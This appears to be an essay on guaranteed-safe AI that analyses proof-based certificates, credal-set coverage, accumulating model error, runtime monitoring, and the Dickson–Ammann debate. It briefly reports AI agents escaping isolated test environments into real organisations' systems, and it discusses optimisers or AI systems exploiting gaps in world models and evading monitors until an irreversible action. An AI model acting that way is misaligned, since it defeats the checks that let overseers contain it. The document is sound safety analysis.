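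### Whether inaction is safe

When a safeguard refuses an action, the usual fallback is to do nothing. An operator who values an idle day at exactly 0 assumes that idling carries no risk. If the contamination of 0.0001 per step also applies to an idle plant, idling exceeds the limit after 304 steps too. Exempting the idle plant is an assumption about the world that the engineers have to justify.

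It may be easy to show that doing nothing is safe when a tank is empty, but it isn't safe when pressure in the tank is rising. If the relief valve fails with probability up to 0.05, a safeguard with a limit of 0.03 will block the command to open it, which guarantees that the valve stays shut. The safeguard should instead compare the upper probabilities of harm from acting and from not acting, and permit the option with the lower one. Bengio and colleagues' later guardrail already compares acting with abstaining.

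A safeguard that holds back a command while it searches for a proof delays control, and delay alone can do damage. Chen and colleagues found that control delays cut a simulated legged robot's score by about two thirds, because a robot that reacts late while balancing falls over instead of moving more slowly.

The verifier therefore needs to treat the fallback as a policy whose upper probability of harm changes with the system's state. Suppose that stopping a batch of chemicals has an upper probability of harm of 0.01 before heating and 0.06 afterwards, while finishing a heated batch has one of 0.05. A verifier that checks only the heating step might approve it, and then neither stopping nor finishing would meet the limit of 0.03. The verifier has to refuse before heating begins, while stopping still meets the limit.

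## Checking whether the real world lies inside the set

A verifier relies on its credal set whether it refuses to let heating begin or issues a certificate. A worst-case certificate proves that if the real process is in the set, the probability of harm is at most $u$. The proof provides no evidence that the real process is in the set, a condition called coverage.

### The bound when coverage may fail

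Let $d$ be the probability that the real process lies outside the set. If we assume nothing about what happens there, harm could be certain, so the overall probability of harm is at most

$$(1-d)\,u+d.$$

For $u=0.0001$ and $d=0.01$, this bound is about 0.0101. The limit in the certificate is one harm in ten thousand, but the engineers can justify a limit of only about one in a hundred, and 99 per cent of that comes from $d$. A perfect controller, with $u=0$, would lower the bound only to 0.01. To lower it to 0.001 with $u$ still at 0.0001, the engineers would have to reduce $d$ to about 0.0009.

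This is the formula for a contamination set with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$, but here $d$ expresses doubt about the whole model. The formula also needs a probability that the set contains the real world, which may seem odd to engineers who use a credal set because they lack grounds for a single probability. But an upper limit on $d$ is enough, because the bound rises with $d$.

Widening the set lowers $d$ but raises $u$. Suppose the engineers have three candidate limits for the relief valve's failure probability and judge how likely the real value is to exceed each.

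| Upper end of the set, $u$ | Chance that the real value is higher, $d$ | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0298 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0548 |

Only the middle set meets the tolerance of 0.03. The narrow set fails because too much risk remains outside it, and the wide set fails because the risk it allows within it is too high.

Protection that works even when the model is wrong can help much more. If the probability of harm outside the set is at most $v$, the last term becomes $dv$. If a blast wall around the tank has a 0.05 probability of failing to contain a burst, the bound in the first example falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0006, provided that whatever makes the model wrong does not also weaken the wall.

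### Errors that accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the assurance for model error by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error probability per step and $n$ is the number of steps. Even a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the assurance quickly. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and each step takes a minute, the assurance is 0.905 after 1,000 steps (about 17 hours) and 0.368 after 10,000 (about a week). Keeping it at 0.99 for 10,000 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million.

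The formula requires that, whenever the model has been right so far, it goes wrong on the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the engineers know only that each step, considered alone, has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed assurance after $n$ steps is only $1-n\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, this is 0.9 after 1,000 steps and zero after 10,000.

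A model that ignores corrosion is different because it is wrong from the first step. The probability of such an error belongs in $d$ and does not grow with time. A plant can have both problems. With $d=0.01$, the assurance after 1,000 steps is then $0.99\times0.905$, or about 0.896.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves another period. Shorter periods make each proof easier. But ten periods of 1,000 steps offer as many chances for error as one period of 10,000, and $0.905^{10}$ is again about 0.37. Renewal reduces the risk from model error only if someone uses each period to compare the model with what has happened.

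### What every member can get wrong

Even a carefully chosen set can be wrong in several ways:

- A variable that matters may be missing from every member.
- The boundary may be in the wrong place, as it was when the engineers chose 0.025 for a corroded valve.
- The set may treat parts as independent when something connects them.
- The event that the specification calls "harm" may differ from the harm people care about.

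Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives a particle physics example of a missing variable. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, nobody considered that local railway traffic might affect measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. After a long investigation, physicists traced them to current leaking from the railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

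A larger set over the same variables can't always make up for such an omission. Suppose the chemical plant's model describes only the tank's pressure and the valve's position. Opening the valve releases gas, and on still days the gas collects on a nearby road. Every member of the credal set is a distribution over pressures and valve positions, so none assigns any probability to gas on the road. Widening the valve's interval to the full range from 0 to 1 wouldn't change this. The engineers would have to think of the missing variable and add it to the model.

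A larger set can help if the missing variable acts only through quantities already in the model. Cold weather, for example, does not invalidate the bound as long as the valve's failure probability stays within its interval. But the set must also allow for any dependence the missing variable creates.

Suppose the tank has two valves that both receive every command, each with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05. If the model treats them as independent, the upper probability that both fail is 0.0025. In reality, they share a power supply that fails with probability 0.02, and each valve fails independently with probability 0.01 when the power is on. Each valve's overall failure probability is about 0.03, which is inside its interval, but the probability that both fail is 0.0201, about eight times the model's upper bound.

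Raising the upper end of each interval to 0.10 would increase the bound only to 0.01, which is still too low. Dropping the independence assumption gives a valid bound of 0.05 with the original intervals, because the valves can't both fail more often than either one fails. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that safety engineers multiply the failure rates of redundant components, and that this requires independence.

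The last gap is between harm as the specification defines it and actual harm. If the specification defines harm as a pressure reading above the limit, a gauge stuck at a normal reading will satisfy it even if the tank bursts. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm can match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. They also report that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical.

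### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

The probability of a harmful coverage failure depends on both the model and how developers choose the policy. Suppose a thousand policies pass the verifier, and one of them causes harm through a variable that the model omits. A developer who picked a policy at random would get the harmful one with probability 0.001. An optimiser picks the policy with the highest reward, so it will pick the harmful one every time if that policy earns even slightly more than the others.

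This is quite likely, because precautions usually take extra resources. A controller that relieves pressure by venting gas might use less energy than one that cools the tank. In a model without the road, venting has no disadvantage, so the optimiser can choose it without any information about the road or a goal of causing harm.

A more capable AI system might also look for such gaps deliberately. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) and an Anthropic disclosure of 30 July 2026 describe AI agents that broke into the live systems of real organisations from supposedly isolated test environments.

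Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, argued for formal proofs in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* because he expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability. This is a good argument against relying on unverified software, but a system that can find every flaw in such software may also find what a world model leaves out.

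### How often stated ranges miss

Past ranges that people were confident in offer some evidence about how large $d$ might be. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. If the old uncertainties were right, about 2 per cent of new results would differ from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that this share, which is Henrion and Fischhoff's surprise index, was between about 10 and 40 per cent.

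*A selected history of expectation bias in physics* discusses one exception. The ratio between two versions of the ohm should have been one, and measurements of it clustered around one so closely that the probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 200. Physicists who knew the expected answer had apparently biased their work towards it. Agreement between experts can therefore be misleading. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today, so a credal set built from those measurements could easily have excluded the real value.

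Bailey studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of differences that exceeded two, three and five times that uncertainty.

| Field | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected for a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
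| medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

For the last row, many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Even when national laboratories compared important measurement standards, 6.2 per cent of the differences exceeded five times the combined uncertainty.

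More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. Bailey notes that errors in the measurement model or in the theory behind it do not shrink as the sample grows. Researchers look for these errors by changing the apparatus, the place or the method and checking whether the result changes. But they can't change everything at once, and an error will probably go unnoticed if its effect is within the expected uncertainty.

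Ranges based on judgement have a similar record. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the truth typically falls outside 20 to 45 per cent of the ranges that experts and lay people give as 98 per cent likely to contain it, and outside 55 to 75 per cent of those they give as 50 per cent likely to contain it. Alpert and Raiffa found in 1969 that twice as many true values fell outside such 50 per cent ranges as inside, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). They did not think telling people to widen their ranges was enough, because errors varied so much between people and questions.

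Some experts do much better. Weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities of rain, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Physicians' estimates of their patients' chances of survival are also reasonably accurate. The designers of a new kind of AI system have had much less practice of this sort.

If a set that is supposed to cover the truth 98 per cent of the time misses it 20 per cent of the time, $d$ is 0.2 and the overall bound is at least 0.2, however small $u$ is. This bound is probably too pessimistic for many certificates. A valve that is more reliable than its range allows causes no danger, and one with a failure probability of 0.051 instead of 0.05 is only slightly more dangerous. Engineers can also make their sets wider than the ranges they are 98 per cent confident in. But given experts' record, a $d$ of 0.0001 is hard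 to justify by their confidence alone.

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) proposed using past errors to correct for this overconfidence. In the version that Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe, the probability of an error larger than two reported standard deviations is about 0.25 for physical and environmental measurements and almost 0.5 for projections of population and energy use, compared with 0.05 under a normal distribution. A regulator could keep a similar record of how often developers' credal sets turned out to be wrong, but it would take years to build and would include only the omissions that someone eventually noticed.

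### How far the defence holds

Ammann accepts that no model represents the world perfectly, but she replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true without giving the exact temperature. She proposes using imprecise or infra-Bayesian probability to build models that make such claims.

A set is a weaker assumption than any one of its members, but it still includes every assumption they all share. If every member treats the two valves as independent, the set is as wrong about the power supply as any single member.

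Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that explicit assumptions allow outside scrutiny. They note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to specify the assumptions behind their safety claims, and that regulators can challenge those assumptions. An auditor at the plant could ask why the valve's upper bound is 0.05, or why the model treats the valves as independent. These questions would be much harder to ask if the assumptions were implicit in an AI system's training data. But the road isn't in the model, so the auditor would have to think of it independently.

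In ARIA's second thesis, Ammann asks for tools that would help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An AI system might well think of the road. But if the same system wrote the model, it could miss the same things when checking it.

Observations can refute a credal set, though they can usually refute a single distribution sooner because its predictions are more specific. Widening a set makes it more likely to contain the real process but harder to refute if it doesn't. At the extreme, no data on the model's variables can refute the set of all distributions over them.

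Ammann also repeats the defence that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and doubts that guaranteed safe AI needs more contentious ones than other approaches. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers testing but never says what the tests assume. However, the assumptions differ, because a proof covers only what someone put in the model, while a trial at the real plant includes the road, the power supply and everything else there, including what nobody thought of, at least as it was on that day. But a trial will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million runs or that an attacker has to trigger. Developers should therefore use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a range of methods.

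Another argument against the claim that the world is too complex to model is that an AI system that could seriously threaten humanity would probably need to make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't audit. A verifier also has a harder task than a harmful planner, because it has to rule out every route to harm, while the planner needs only one that works.

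### Monitoring the system while it runs

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and disabling the system if any appear. They add that the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Nobody has proved how accurate this approximation is, but a monitor could detect when real bounces differ from the simulated ones and hand over to a backup controller.

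A monitor for a credal set should raise the alarm only when the data are improbable under every member. Suppose the set limits the valve's failure probability to at most 0.05. After $k$ failures in $n$ commands, the monitor can compare a higher failure probability $q$ with 0.05 by calculating

$$M_n=\Big(\frac{q}{0.05}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{1-q}{0.95}\Big)^{n-k}.$$

If the real failure probability is at most 0.05 on every command, $M_n$ never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 100 then has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off.

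If the real failure probability is $q$, the alarm comes after about $\ln(100)/D$ commands, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05 from $q$.

| Real failure probability | Commands before the alarm | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 4,600 | about 280 |
| 0.10 | about 220 | about 22 |
| 0.50 | about 6 | about 3 |

At one command a day, the monitor would take more than 12 years to detect a failure probability of 0.06 and about seven months to detect one of 0.10. In practice, detection would take somewhat longer, because the engineers don't know which $q$ to use and would have to try several.

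These delays may be acceptable if an operator can open a second valve by hand whenever the first one fails, but they are unacceptable if a single failure can burst the tank.

Rare disasters are harder still to monitor. Suppose a certificate limits the probability of an accident to 0.0001 a day, but the real probability is 0.01. An accident multiplies the corresponding ratio by 100, while each day without one reduces it by about 1 per cent. If the first accident happens on day 100, the ratio is only 37 and the monitor raises no alarm. People would investigate after one accident, but the harm would already have happened.

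Engineers therefore need to monitor warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt, such as a valve that opens more slowly each month. This requires a model that predicts how fast the valve should open and a sensor that measures how fast it does. The sensor must suit the hazard, since a pressure gauge will not detect gas on the road. Monitoring also gives no useful warning if an AI system behaves exactly as the model predicts until it takes one irreversible action.

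Ammann describes a design in which the main proof doesn't have to cover as much of the future. The verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks only that the advanced controller will keep the system in a region from which a simpler controller can recover. When the system is about to leave that region, the simpler controller takes over. This makes verification easier, but engineers still rely on a world model to define the region and predict when the system will leave it.

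Even an imperfect monitor can lower the bound on harm more than a better proof can. Suppose the monitor detects 80 per cent of model failures in time, and the backup then fails to prevent harm with probability 0.05. If the real world lies outside the set, the probability of harm is now at most $0.2+0.8\times0.05=0.24$. With $u=0.0001$ and $d=0.01$, the overall bound falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0025, whereas perfecting the controller would only lower it to 0.01. However, the engineers have to justify the figure of 80 per cent for failures they haven't foreseen. If the monitor and the backup depend on the same power supply as the valves, one fault could disable them all.

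Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports monitoring but replied to Ammann that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. His objection applies to an unconditional guarantee, but a certificate relative to a credal set holds only if the set contains the real world, and monitoring is one of the few ways to check that after deployment. Another commenter made the better objection that the word "guaranteed" in the name does not suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.

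### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world are unlikely in the near term. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of its onboard computer system but did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If both figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

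Dickson thinks the rest of the world is too complex to model with the necessary precision. He says that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating the virus and the entire body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Data about the starting conditions are another obstacle, since a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He also expects that by the time AI can help enough with such modelling, it will already be too dangerous.

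Ammann replies that safety does not require such precise predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter. She accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but Dickson also mentions that someone could use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell. A model of how viruses enter cells does not include that possibility, so even a very conservative rule about infection can miss it.

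Omohundro suggests a narrower task. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but the proof would not depend on a model of the human body. More generally, he advises designing systems so that their safety is easy to prove, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

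This works best when the system has few ways to affect its surroundings. One commenter on Dickson's article asks how a developer could prove that a program's harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The developer would need a model of that server, including the bug. Requiring a proof that the program never contacts another server would avoid the problem but rule out many useful programs.

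Omohundro also argues that known physics fully describes everyday phenomena, and that engineering models rest on it. Another commenter objects that engineers' approximations are specific to each application and often depend on measurements rather than derivations from physical laws. Engineers also build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model well. Those margins are a kind of over-approximation, but engineers base them on experience with particular materials and machines, and may not have enough experience with a new technology.

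Dickson raises a further problem that a better world model would not solve. Someone who buys a DNA synthesis machine with a safety proof must also know that the proof describes that particular machine, with no hidden faults or later modifications. He concludes that such proofs would need thorough and continuous physical inspections. In ARIA's second thesis, Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that work on supply-chain security and confidential computing might help.

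The two sides are closer on scope than their language suggests. Ammann says the approach is best for areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates have such closed domains in mind when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful.

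That claim is too sweeping for a relief valve with a long test record, because engineers can often find a set that probably contains the real failure probability and is still narrow enough to pass. The claim is much more plausible for people. Ammann wants the approach to help with AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked her how one would over-approximate that. As with the plant's operators, a set of every possible response would make the verifier block nearly everything, and a smaller set would require evidence that people never respond in the ways it leaves out.
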